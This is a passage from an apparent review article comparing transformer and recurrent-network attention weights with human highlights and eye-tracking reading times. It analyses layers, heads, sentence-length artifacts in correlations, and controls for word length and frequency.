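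The researchers then trained two recurrent networks to classify the reviews, one reading from left to right and the other in both directions. Each had an attention layer that calculated the weights as:

α = softmax(uᵀ tanh(Wh + b))

Here h is the network's vector at each word, and the network learns W, b and u in training. The table gives the ROC AUC between pairs of people, and between each network's attention and individual people.

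| Review length | People with one another | Attention, both directions | Attention, one direction | Accuracy, both directions | Accuracy, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.73–0.75 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 100 words | 0.71–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 200 words | 0.69–0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On 50-word reviews, the two networks were almost equally accurate, but only the one that reads in both directions had attention much like a person's highlights. A network can therefore classify reviews well without giving high weights to the words people choose. Sen and colleagues suggest that attention in the two-directional network is closer to people's highlights because the network has information from the whole text at every word. In the other network, the vector at each word summarises everything before it, so a large weight on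 a late word can reflect information from an early one.

For negative reviews, the researchers used a standard list of positive and negative words to count how many of each the people and the networks selected. People highlighted 0.20 positive words for every negative word, and the network reading in both directions selected 0.19. The one-directional network selected 2.28. Its attention maps would therefore highlight more positive words than negative ones in these reviews, even though it usually classified them correctly as negative.

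The networks' attention also matched people's highlights less well as reviews got longer. At 200 words, the network that read in both directions matched them only slightly better than the other network did. People still agreed with one another nearly as well as on short reviews, so noisier highlights can explain only a little of the fall. Long reviews more often contain conflicting opinions, and the networks were also less accurate on them.

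The human and attention figures are not strictly comparable, because all-or-nothing highlights leave many words tied and ROC AUC gives only half credit for a tie. If one person marks 10 words of a 50-word review and another marks 12, a ROC AUC of 0.73 means they share about six. Attention's 0.70 therefore probably overstates how close it came to human agreement. A fairer comparison would score only attention's top 10 or 12 words.

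### Transformer layers and heads

Recurrent networks like these had one attention layer, which combined the words just before the classifier. In a transformer, how well attention agrees with people depends much more on which layer and head the weights come from.

In *HateXplain*, a study of hate speech, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab and had annotators classify them as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators highlighted an average of about 5.5 tokens per hateful or offensive post, while posts across the whole dataset average 23 tokens.

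*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results on this dataset for models that had not learned from the highlights. BERT's attention was clearly more plausible by AUPRC, scoring 0.778 against 0.643 for a recurrent network that reads in both directions. But the recurrent network did slightly better on overlap with whole marked phrases, with an IOU-F1 of 0.167 against 0.130. BERT's attention ranked the marked words highly without selecting complete phrases.

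Eilertsen and colleagues also examined a single BERT head, in the ninth of 12 layers, and found almost the opposite. Before any training on highlights, the weights from the marker token to the words correlated at −0.084 with the human marks. In a post about immigrants, the head's largest weight was on "you", although annotators considered "hate" and "all" decisive. In a Portuguese version of BERT, the corresponding correlation was −0.385.

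Marker tokens may account for some of the negative correlation. In one Portuguese example, the untrained model gave 63% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, which annotators could not highlight. Including markers in the calculation would lower the correlation, even if the remaining weights matched people's highlights well.

The researchers compared six layers, and all 12 heads of one layer, but only after training the attention on the highlights. All of them scored nearly the same, with an AUPRC of about 0.75. These results show that many heads can learn to match people's highlights, but not which heads do so without this training.

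In a 2026 comparison on the same dataset, Mihaila averaged all 12 heads of BERT's last layer and got an intermediate result. Token F1 was 0.36, compared with 0.29 for random selection. Attention did better than LIME (0.29) and about the same as integrated gradients (0.35), a form of gradient saliency. But two methods that use gradients differently, one of which also uses attention, reached 0.39 and 0.40.

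The hate-speech result is the most reliable of Mihaila's three. According to the main text, two people independently wrote the test rationales for film reviews and grammar, but according to the appendix, people checked rationales from a language model. If the appendix is right, the scores for those two tasks partly measure agreement with another model.

An older paper, Stevens and Su's *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (2020), has the clearest comparison of layers without training on rationales. Stevens and Su trained BERT and two variants, RoBERTa and SciBERT, to judge whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing. They used the words that professional editors had changed as the human rationales, with 1,321 spelling corrections and 6,741 edits that only deleted text. These rationales avoid a problem with highlights, because the editors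 were correcting the sentences rather than explaining a judgement afterwards.

The main measure was mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 if it ranks the faulty word first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, with an adjustment for edits of several words. RoBERTa's last-layer attention scored 0.83 on spelling mistakes and 0.60 on deletions, compared with 0.68 and 0.32 for the size of the gradient. The researchers also give AUPRC figures, but these are lowest where attention ranks the faulty words highest, so they probably contain an error.

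Stevens and Su then repeated the test in each layer. Early layers matched the editors better on spelling mistakes than on deletions, as the researchers had predicted. A reader can spot a spelling mistake from a single word but usually needs the whole sentence to see that a phrase is unnecessary. BERT's match with the editors fell at layer 11 because attention there went heavily to full stops, so the match did not improve steadily with depth.

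SciBERT, which was pretrained on academic papers, attended strongly to misspellings in earlier layers. Its last-layer attention scored only 0.74 on these sentences, although the model was the best of the three at detecting that they needed editing. Looking only at the last layer would understate how well SciBERT's attention can match the words people mark.

A good match was also a weak guide to whether the model's answer was correct. The misspelling received the most attention of any word in 81% of cases where RoBERTa correctly recognised that a misspelled sentence needed editing, and in 58% of cases where it wrongly judged the sentence to be fine.

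BERT was about 12% more confident in its correct answers when its attention ranked the editors' words highest. Stevens and Su see this as a sign that BERT classified the sentences similarly to people. They also mention a simpler possibility, that obvious mistakes are easy both to classify and to locate.

### Disagreement and missing marks

Attention can also agree poorly with human rationales because annotators disagree with each other about which words to highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.49 for the highlights in HateXplain and 0.62 in a Portuguese dataset, where two experts annotated comments about politicians. Annotator agreement was also generally low on all but three of the datasets in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*.

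Some of the disagreement in HateXplain may come from the annotation procedure. Mathew and colleagues asked annotators to highlight words that could justify a post's final label, but they could not always get the people who had originally labelled the post, so a highlight may be one person's justification for someone else's decision.

People can also mark different words because they reached different conclusions. In one post from the dataset, two annotators marked "illegal" and classified the post as hateful. A third marked "idiot" and classified it as offensive. A majority vote keeps "illegal" and drops "idiot". A model that also classified the post as offensive and gave "idiot" a large weight would lose points for matching the third annotator.

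Sen and colleagues describe a restaurant review that one annotator labelled positive, another negative and a third neither. The first highlighted "go for it", and the second highlighted "otherwise look elsewhere". Some annotators also usually highlighted single words, while others highlighted whole sentences.

Averaging the annotators' marks keeps more of this variation, but it can change the scores greatly. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, one method for training attention on the Portuguese highlights reached an IOU-F1 of 0.72 with majority marks, while a version that learned from averaged marks and labels reached only 0.11. AUPRC fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.66, because the second model still ranked many of the marked words highly, even though the words it selected overlapped poorly with the marks.

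Attention also scores lower when it finds real evidence that no one marked, as in the earlier example of the "horrendous" film. The original annotators of the film reviews marked 7.5% of the tokens in the validation texts. When DeYoung and colleagues asked annotators to mark all the evidence in 50 reviews, the share rose to 19.1%. In the medical articles, it rose from 1.4% to 4.5%.

Suppose the ten words with the most attention in a review are all genuine evidence, but the first annotator marked only four of them. The same attention weights would have a precision of 0.4 against the original marks and 1 against complete marks. The AUPRC of 0.417 comes from test reviews with fuller marks, which also raise the score that random weights would get. Attention and random weights would probably both score much lower on the original marks.

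## Does attention follow readers' eyes, and in which layers and heads?

Reading times don't depend on an annotator's decision about how much evidence to mark, but when researchers compared them with attention in encoder models, some still found almost no agreement and others found correlations above 0.7. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of layer. BERT's attention follows reading times fairly closely in the first layer but hardly at all in the last. Some researchers also pooled words from different sentences in a way that can raise the correlation. Several later papers also misread the figures from an influential early study.

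### The figures from the film plots

In that study, Sood and colleagues recorded the gaze of 23 people who read 32 film plots and answered questions about them. They compared it with three kinds of neural network trained to answer similar questions: LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), CNNs (networks that process short runs of neighbouring words) and XLNet (a transformer related to BERT). They used the nine best models of each kind.

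For each of the 32 plots, the researchers took the KL divergence between the models' average attention and the readers' average gaze, and counted how many of the nine models answered the question correctly. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these two numbers across plots.

| Network | Accuracy on the full validation set | Correlation between correct models and divergence from gaze | p-value |
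|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 | below 0.001 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 | below 0.001 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 | 0.381 |

Lower divergence means a closer match, so the −0.73 means the LSTMs' attention was more like the readers' gaze on plots where more of the LSTMs answered correctly. It does not measure how closely their attention matched gaze overall.

Later papers treat these figures as correlations between attention and gaze. Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022, *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*) write that LSTM and CNN attention correlated strongly and negatively with the eye data, and that XLNet's attention had a correlation of −0.16. If that were right, the LSTMs would have attended least to the words that people looked at longest. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025, *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*) and Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *Human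 attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*) also cite the study as finding no meaningful correlation between a transformer's attention and gaze. The p-value shows that each data point was a plot, not a word. A correlation of −0.16 has a p-value of about 0.38 with 32 data points, but it would have been highly significant with the roughly 7,000 words in the plots.

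The XLNet models answered nearly every question correctly, so there was little variation in accuracy for the divergence to correlate with. The LSTM and CNN correlations are probably too high for ordinary plots, because the researchers chose 16 plots on which most of these models had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded. Leaving out the cases in between usually strengthens a correlation.

Sood and colleagues also compared the divergences themselves and found that the LSTMs' attention was closer to gaze than XLNet's by 0.003 on average, a small but statistically significant difference. The CNNs did not differ significantly from either. It is hard to say whether 0.003 matters without a baseline, such as the divergence between equal weights and gaze.

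The gaze data were also fairly noisy, since each plot's average came from only about five people. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* (Wu, Bolliger and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much this can matter. On film-review sentences in another dataset, a model's word scores correlated at 0.61 with reading times averaged over all participants, but only at 0.41, on average, with a single participant's reading times.

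Sood and colleagues took XLNet's attention weights only from the last of its 24 layers, so they did not test whether attention in its earlier layers resembles human reading.

### The last layer

Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, more directly compared the attention on each word with the time people spent reading it. The reading times came from GECO, in which 14 native English speakers read a whole Agatha Christie novel, and ZuCo, in which 30 people read single sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. The models were BERT and two lighter variants, DistilBERT and ALBERT, none of them fine-tuned for a specific task.

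The researchers compared last-layer attention with gradient saliency. To calculate saliency, they hid one token at a time, had the model predict it from the rest of the sentence, and measured how sensitive the prediction was to each token:

sᵢⱼ = ‖∂f(tᵢ)/∂xⱼ‖

Here f(tᵢ) is the model's score for the correct token at the hidden position i, and xⱼ is the vector of token j. A token's saliency is the sum of its values over all predictions. The table gives Spearman correlations with reading times. The researchers calculated these correlations within each sentence and then averaged them.

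| | BERT | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, GECO | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Saliency, ZuCo | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Last-layer attention, GECO | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Last-layer attention, ZuCo | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Shuffled scores gave correlations of zero. Correlations varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 0.39 in GECO and 0.22 in ZuCo. But the averages cover 4,926 sentences in GECO and 924 in ZuCo, so chance can't explain the gap between saliency and attention.

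Saliency keeps its advantage when no words are hidden. Wu and colleagues showed the model each full sentence once and calculated the gradient of its score for the correct label, such as "positive". After BERT was trained on the task, its saliency had a correlation of 0.61 with reading times for film reviews and 0.53 for Wikipedia sentences. With random weights instead of learned ones, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.08, so most of the agreement came from training.

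Hollenstein and Beinborn conclude that human reading patterns correlate strongly with saliency but not with attention. Their conclusion about attention is too broad, because they tested only the last layer.

They also mention that attention weights are often almost uniform in higher layers, which could explain the poor match. Measurements by Brandl and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for BERT. They calculated the entropy of each set of scores, which is highest when every word has the same share. On film-review sentences, BERT's last-layer attention had an average entropy of 2.37 bits, compared with 3.44 for human gaze and a maximum of 4.09. This is roughly equivalent to an even spread over five words for BERT and 11 for human gaze, out of a possible 17. BERT's attention was therefore more concentrated than human gaze, and apparently on different words.

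### The first layer

Bensemann and colleagues tested every layer of 31 variants of 11 transformers, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet. They left out decoders such as GPT-2 because their method required every token to be able to attend to every other token. They did not train any of the models further.

For each token, they averaged the attention it received over all heads and all the tokens in its sentence. They divided each word's attention and reading time by their sentence totals, pooled all the words in a dataset and calculated one Spearman correlation. Their six datasets gave nine sets of results because two contained more than one study or task.

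Attention in every layer had a significant positive correlation with reading times. The correlation was highest in the first layer in 66.2% of cases. When another layer's correlation was higher, the first layer's was only 0.055 lower on average. Multilingual models and many compact ones were exceptions to this pattern. ALBERT's correlations were almost the same in every layer, probably because its layers share parameters.

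The next table gives the first-layer correlations for two well-known models and the lowest and highest correlations among the 17 model types in the paper. Each figure is an average over a model's sizes.

| What people read | BERT, uncased | RoBERTa | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel (GECO) | 0.816 | 0.709 | 0.678–0.824 |
| Short texts, to detect sarcasm | 0.791 | 0.755 | 0.715–0.791 |
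| Sentences from unpublished novels | 0.746 | 0.632 | 0.532–0.746 |
| Sentences, for comprehension (ZuCo task 2) | 0.722 | 0.537 | 0.470–0.722 |
| News, magazines and fiction (Provo) | 0.710 | 0.523 | 0.391–0.710 |
| Sentences, to judge sentiment (ZuCo task 1) | 0.693 | 0.504 | 0.379–0.693 |
| Film plots, first study | 0.626 | 0.453 | 0.358–0.626 |
| Film plots, second study | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.271–0.434 |
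| Sentences, with a question on the screen (ZuCo task 3) | 0.324 | 0.291 | 0.289–0.348 |

The uncased version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case, had the highest correlation in seven of the nine sets of results.

Larger models did not match gaze noticeably better or worse than smaller ones. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters and its large version 340 million, yet their correlations with gaze were very similar. Bensemann and colleagues compared each variant with the next smallest of its type and found no significant effect of size (p = 0.090), though this doesn't rule out a small one.

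How closely a transformer matches gaze seems to depend more on its training than on its architecture, although the paper's abstract suggests that architecture determines it. In its results, RoBERTa consistently scored lower than BERT, which has the same architecture. Brandl and colleagues also found a closer match for BERT than for RoBERTa, as did Wu and colleagues with gradient saliency. The cause is still unclear. RoBERTa's developers used more text and a different training procedure, and its tokenizer splits words differently.

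Most of BERT's successors do better than BERT on standard language tests, but their attention generally matched readers' gaze less closely. The main exception was DeBERTa's second version, which had strong test results and correlations with gaze close to BERT's.

Bensemann and colleagues also trained BERT to detect sarcasm with a penalty when its first-layer attention differed from the gaze of their most accurate reader. The penalty significantly lowered accuracy when the model started from random weights and learned from 693 examples. It made no significant difference when the model started from BERT's pretrained weights, or when there were only 70 examples.

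### How sentence length can inflate the correlation

Some of the correlations in the table are probably too high because Bensemann and colleagues pooled shares from short and long sentences, which produces a correlation even without any agreement within sentences.

An invented example with two sentences shows how large the effect can be. One sentence has two words and the other has ten. The model gives every word in a sentence the same attention, so its weights contain no information about which words matter. Suppose that both words in the short sentence have larger shares of gaze than any word in the long one, which is likely because their shares must average 0.50. Ranking the 12 words from the smallest share to the largest gives:

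| | Share of attention | Rank by attention | Ranks by gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in the two-word sentence | 0.50 | 11.5 | 11 and 12 |
| Each word in the ten-word sentence | 0.10 | 5.5 | 1 to 10, in any order |

Words with tied attention get the average of the ranks they occupy. When there are ties, the Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks:

ρ = 60 / √(60 × 143) = 0.65

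The numerator, 60, is the sum of the products of each word's attention and gaze distances from the average rank, 6.5. The numbers under the root are the sums of the squared distances, 60 for attention and 143 for gaze. The result is 0.65 whatever the order of the ten words, although attention does not distinguish any word from its neighbours.

Such unequal lengths exaggerate the effect. If the sentences instead had 10 and 12 words, and a word from the shorter sentence had the larger share of gaze in 72 of the 120 possible pairs, uniform attention would have a correlation of only 0.17. Real datasets contain sentences of many lengths, so the size of the effect depends on how much those lengths vary.

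Bensemann and colleagues removed one-word sentences because both shares are always 1 in them, which inflated the correlations. Two-word and three-word sentences cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

The results for GECO fit this explanation. Its text is a novel, which mixes brief lines of dialogue with long sentences, and even the lowest-scoring model type reached 0.678 on it. Differences in sentence length would raise every model's score, whatever its attention weights. Another possible cause is that all the models give more attention to long words.

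Bensemann and colleagues also compared normalising the film-plot data within each sentence and within each paragraph. XLNet's last-layer attention had correlations of 0.428 and 0.327 with reading times in the two studies when shares were calculated within sentences, but neither correlation was significant when they were calculated within paragraphs. Many of the other models' correlations also became much weaker with paragraph normalisation.

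This helps explain why the studies conflict. Wu and colleagues say they conflict because Sood and colleagues took the largest weights from the last layer, while Bensemann and colleagues averaged weights from the first. But the XLNet correlations of 0.428 and 0.327 also came from the last layer, and XLNet's first layer did no better (0.369 and 0.287, averaged over two model sizes). For XLNet, normalisation made more difference than the choice of layer.

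The paragraph results may instead understate how closely attention matches reading times. Bensemann and colleagues gave the models one sentence at a time, so a token in a short sentence received more attention on average than one in a long sentence. If they also did this for the paragraphs, dividing by the paragraph total would not have removed the difference. Reading times have no such built-in link to sentence length, so the difference could have lowered the measured agreement.

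Calculating correlations within each sentence avoids both problems. Another solution is to multiply each word's share by the number of words in its sentence, so that the average is always 1. In the example of the two-word and ten-word sentences, every word's attention would then be 1, and the apparent agreement would disappear.

### Layers compared within sentences

BERT's first layer still matches gaze well when correlations are calculated within each sentence, so that sentence length can't affect the result. Brandl and colleagues calculated these correlations using ZuCo recordings of 12 people who judged the sentiment of film reviews or looked for relations in Wikipedia sentences. Their first-layer scores come from attention flow, which for a single layer amounts to using that layer's own weights. Their last-layer scores are averages over that layer's heads.

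| Model and layer | Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first layer | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| BERT-large, first layer | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| BERT-large, last layer | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| RoBERTa, first layer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| T5, first layer | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| T5, last layer | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The first layer scores far higher for all four models. BERT's 0.60 on Wikipedia is not far below the 0.72 that Brandl and colleagues measured between people's natural and task reading of the same sentences. Attention flow traced back from BERT's last layer scored almost the same as BERT's first layer (0.63 and 0.61), so flow's advantage over last-layer weights may come largely from the first layer.

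These results cast doubt on the last row of the table from Bensemann and colleagues. Bensemann and colleagues suggest that correlations in ZuCo task 3 were low because readers could see the question and search for the answer, but the Wikipedia results above come from the same task. Brandl and colleagues found a first-layer correlation of 0.60 for BERT, or 0.55 with all words pooled, while Bensemann and colleagues report 0.324.

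Mouratidi and Poesio also analysed this task and found an average correlation of 0.56 for BERT's first layer over six measures of eye movement, compared with 0.69 for ordinary reading. Searching for information therefore seems to weaken the match, but by much less than the 0.324 implies. All 17 model types scored between 0.289 and 0.348 on this task, so a problem in preparing the human data, such as matching reading times to the wrong words, could have lowered every score, though this is only a guess.

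Mouratidi and Poesio found that BERT's agreement with gaze generally declined after the first layer. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares models with people reading answers written by language models, also reports that correlations for encoders were highest in the first layer, with significant correlations in the middle layers. Decoders, by contrast, often agree more closely with gaze in the middle and upper layers, as *Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective* (2023) also reports.

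One likely reason for the first layer's advantage is that its attention depends on vectors that do not yet contain information from other words. Its weights can therefore reflect properties of single words, such as how common they are, and these properties also affect reading times. More speculatively, Bensemann and colleagues suggest that BERT's lower layers correspond to text entering the eyes and its middle layers to later processing, because earlier research had found that the middle layers best predicted brain activity during reading. A correlation with reading times alone can't establish such a correspondence, especially if properties of single words are enough to explain the correlation.

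### Individual heads

Averaging the heads of a layer could hide a few that follow gaze closely. To check this for the last layer, Brandl and colleagues chose, for each sentence, the head whose weights correlated best with the reading times. Although this selection favored the last layer, the correlations were generally weaker than those from attention flow, so averaging alone does not explain the layer's poor results.

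Zou and colleagues examined all the heads of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa together. They used 800 passages of 117 to 456 words from English exams for Chinese high schools. For each question, 25 Chinese university students with good English read the question, then the passage, and chose an answer. The models had the same task.

Each model had 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers took the weight that each head gave to a word from the marker token at the start of the input, which gave them 144 weights per word. They then used linear regression to predict the word's total reading time:

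predicted reading time = b₀ + b₁α₁ + b₂α₂ + … + b₁₄₄α₁₄₄

Each α is the weight from one head, and the b values are the regression coefficients that best fit the human data. The researchers tested the predictions on data not used for fitting. They standardised attention and reading times within each passage instead of each sentence, so short sentences did not automatically get large values of both. The results below are Pearson correlations between predicted and actual reading times, averaged over the three models.

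| Source of the attention weights | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|
| 144 heads with random parameters, fitted to reading times | about 0.3 |
| 144 heads after pretraining, fitted to reading times | about 0.5 |
| 144 heads after training on the questions, simple average | 0.3 |
| Attention in a recurrent network | about 0.1 |

The 0.5 is not directly comparable with the earlier correlations because a regression can give a head a negative coefficient. A head that consistently gives low attention to the words people look at is then as useful as one that gives them high attention. The 0.5 therefore measures how much information about reading times the heads contain together. The simple average is closer to what a person would see in an attention map, and it reached only 0.3.

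The models with random parameters are a baseline because they had learned nothing about language. Their heads can account for about 9% of the variation in reading times, compared with 25% after pretraining (these shares are the squared correlations). Roughly a third of the pretrained models' success therefore required no learning. Part of the reason may be that tokenizers split long words into several tokens, and Zou and colleagues added those tokens' weights together.

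The agreement was also spread widely across heads. In a separate analysis that accounted for text features and each word's relevance to the question, more than 85% of heads helped predict reading times. But with so many words and readers, even a very small contribution can be statistically detectable, so this does not mean that most heads closely resemble human reading.

Zou and colleagues then found that attention heads in shallow layers responded to a word's length, its frequency and how unexpected it was, even in models with random parameters. Heads in deep layers responded to how relevant a word was to the question, but only after the models had trained on the questions. The researchers measured relevance by asking other people to mark up to five key words per passage.

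They suggest this explains the conflicting results for last-layer attention. If training tunes the last layer to the question, its weights will match reading times only when the question strongly affects how people read, and in their data this effect was fairly weak for native speakers. The explanation could apply to the film-plot study, in which native speakers read the plots and XLNet had trained on similar questions. But Hollenstein and Beinborn found equally poor agreement in models that had not trained on such a task. In the film-review data from Brandl and colleagues, BERT's last layer had a correlation of 0.11 before training on the task and 0.03 afterwards, so most of the mismatch existed before that training.

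## How much of the agreement comes from word length and frequency?

First-layer attention follows reading times fairly closely, probably in part because both depend on simple properties of words. Readers look longer at long, rare and unpredictable words, so any score that is high for such words will correlate with gaze. After researchers control for these properties, attention usually explains only a little more of the variation in reading times, and the amount depends heavily on the data and the method.

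### What attention and gaze have in common

Researchers measure how unpredictable a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

The probability p comes from a language model. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits.

In *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), 45 people read passages in Spanish. With the other properties held constant, each extra letter lengthened a word's total reading time by 5 to 6%, and each extra bit of surprisal by about 1.3%. Readers spent less time on frequent words. *Eyettention II* (2026), which covers Chinese and English, also links longer and more surprising words to longer fixations, and the effect of surprisal is clearest in late measures such as total reading time. Readers also skip short, common words most often.

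Attention can also depend on word length and frequency, for reasons unrelated to reading. A reader needs longer for "incomprehensible" than for "dull" partly because it has more letters. A transformer's input is tokens rather than letters, but a long word that is split into several tokens can still get a high score if a researcher adds up their weights.

Partial correlation is one way to remove a shared cause. If A is attention, G is gaze and L is word length, the correlation between attention and gaze with length held constant is:

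r(AG, given L) = (r(AG) − r(AL) × r(GL)) / √((1 − r(AL)²)(1 − r(GL)²))

Suppose word length correlates at 0.7 with attention and 0.8 with gaze. Length alone would then produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 between attention and gaze. The partial correlation controlling for length is zero if the observed correlation is 0.56, and 0.33 if it is 0.70.

Regression can control for several shared causes at once. A researcher first predicts reading times from word length and frequency, then adds attention and checks how much the prediction improves. One measure of improvement is the rise in R², the share of the variation in reading times that the regression explains.

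Length and frequency are closely correlated, at about −0.7 in *Individual corpora predict fast memory retrieval during reading* (2020), so a regression can't cleanly separate their effects. This doesn't matter if the question is only whether attention adds anything beyond both. But attention overlaps with them too, and the procedure attributes all of that overlap to length and frequency.

The same choice arises with surprisal, because rare words also tend to be surprising. In *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024) removed the part of surprisal that frequency could predict. Context then explained a much smaller share of the variation in reading times, and they concluded that earlier researchers may have overstated its role.

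A regression can also remove too little of the effect of word length. If reading time rises with length along a curve but the baseline assumes a straight line, attention may seem to explain the difference. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) includes a stricter baseline that gives every distinct word its own reading time, so the only differences left to predict are those between occurrences of the same word.

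On the other hand, controlling for frequency may hide a real similarity. Rare words often carry more information than common ones, so focusing on them could help both a model and a reader. If attention adds nothing to the baseline, word length and frequency alone would predict gaze equally well, but the attention weights could still be useful to the model.

### Four languages

Morger and colleagues compared BERT models with average reading times in English, Dutch, German and Russian. Within sentences, the best scores correlated with gaze at about 0.8 in German and 0.5 in Russian, Dutch and one of two English datasets. First-layer attention, attention flow and gradient saliency mostly had similar correlations, while last-layer attention had weaker ones.

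Word length alone did at least as well in the two languages for which they give exact figures, correlating with reading times at 0.85 in German and 0.61 in Russian. Frequency was also a strong predictor, at −0.78 in German and −0.51 in Russian. Last-layer attention, which matched gaze poorly, was only weakly related to length and frequency. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Eberle, Brandl and colleagues similarly found that, for film reviews, word frequency matched gaze better than attention flow did.

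Multiplying length's correlation with gaze by its correlation with the model's scores gives an estimate of the correlation that length alone would produce between the scores and gaze. For the German BERT, this is 0.85 × 0.82 = 0.70, compared with the observed 0.8. For saliency in Russian, it is 0.61 × 0.72 = 0.44, compared with about 0.5. These estimates are crude because they combine rounded averages that may come from different scoring methods, but they leave fairly little of the agreement for other factors to explain.

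Morger and colleagues also ran regressions on all the words in each dataset, and these seem to show the opposite. The table gives R² for the monolingual models. The last column is the difference between the "all three" and "length and frequency" columns.

| Reading data | Words per sentence | Length and frequency | First-layer attention alone | All three | Gain from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
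| English, a novel | 1–69 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Dutch, the same novel | 1–60 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| German, textbook passages | 5–51 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| English, reviews and Wikipedia | 1–68 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Russian, single sentences | 5–13 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

In the novel, attention appears to explain far more than word length and frequency do, but the regressions pool words from different sentences, so differences in sentence length can inflate the agreement between attention and gaze. This probably happened in Bensemann and colleagues' study. Morger and colleagues took logarithms of all the values, which does not remove the effect. Word length and frequency are not shares of a sentence's total, so their agreement with gaze is not inflated in this way.

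The results fit this explanation well. Attention adds most in the novel, where sentences range from one word to more than 60, and almost nothing in Russian, where all sentences have 5 to 13 words. In the English novel, last-layer attention also explains nearly as much as first-layer attention (0.59 against 0.60), although it matches gaze much less closely within sentences. Adding sentence length in words to the baseline would test the explanation directly.

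The Russian figures are therefore probably the most informative, even though they cover only 1,357 words. Length and frequency explain 0.49 of the variation. Adding first-layer attention raises this to 0.51, while adding saliency instead raises it to 0.50.

### Individual readers

All these figures use reading times averaged over many people. In *Every word counts* (2022), Brandl and Hollenstein instead compared first-layer attention with each reader's times separately. Their participants read short encyclopaedic texts in one of 13 native languages, and most also read similar texts in English. The researchers calculated a correlation for each person and sentence, then averaged the results.

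For multilingual BERT, the averages ranged from 0.27 for English to 0.57 for Greek. Another multilingual encoder, XLM-R, scored about 0.1 higher, and the encoder-decoder mT5 usually scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than BERT.

Part of the variation between languages comes from how often people skip words. Participants' skipping rates correlated negatively with their agreement with attention, both in their native language (−0.41) and in English as a second language (−0.34). Finnish and Turkish have many long words, which readers seldom skip, and Brandl and Hollenstein suggest that this explains their fairly high scores of 0.51 and 0.48.

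Skilled readers matched attention less well. Among people reading English as a second language, those with better scores on an English vocabulary test tended to have lower correlations with attention (the correlation between the two measures was −0.42). Native English speakers had the lowest correlation of any group on the English texts, at 0.26, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for the others. But most participants had higher correlations in their native language than in English, so the claim in the paper's introduction that native reading matches attention less than second-language reading does is true for the English texts but not in general.

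Some of the effect of skipping may be an artifact of the measure. Every skipped word has a reading time of zero, so if a person skips ten words, all ten tie for last place. Attention ranks those ten words, but we can't tell from the human data whether it ranks them correctly.

Averaging over people removes these ties. If seven of ten readers skip a word and the other three look at it for 200 milliseconds, its average is 60 milliseconds. Skipping depends on word length and frequency, so the average times probably follow these properties more smoothly than any one person's times do. Agreement with the average can therefore be high even when agreement with individuals is modest. For the English novel, multilingual BERT's first layer correlated at only 0.26 with individual readers. Morger and colleagues reached about 0.5 with averaged times, though partly with other models and scores.

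Morger and colleagues averaged the raw reading times before converting them to shares, so slow readers contributed more to the average than fast ones. Brandl and Hollenstein found that people who spent longer on each word also matched attention better, so averaging this way probably makes attention match slightly better. Converting each person's times to shares first would give every reader equal weight. When the reference is an average, the human ceiling should compare each person with the average of the others rather than with one other person.

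### Beyond length, frequency and surprisal

Psycholinguists have run stricter regressions, but mostly on how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier words when it reaches each word, rather than how much attention that word receives. The idea comes from cue-based retrieval, a theory of memory. A reader who reaches a verb has to recall its subject, which is harder when several earlier nouns could fit. Widely spread attention might indicate the same difficulty.

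Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, measured the spread as normalised entropy. For the token at position i, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on that add up to 1 over the earlier tokens, it is:

normalised entropy = −Σ aⱼ log₂(aⱼ) / log₂(i − 1)

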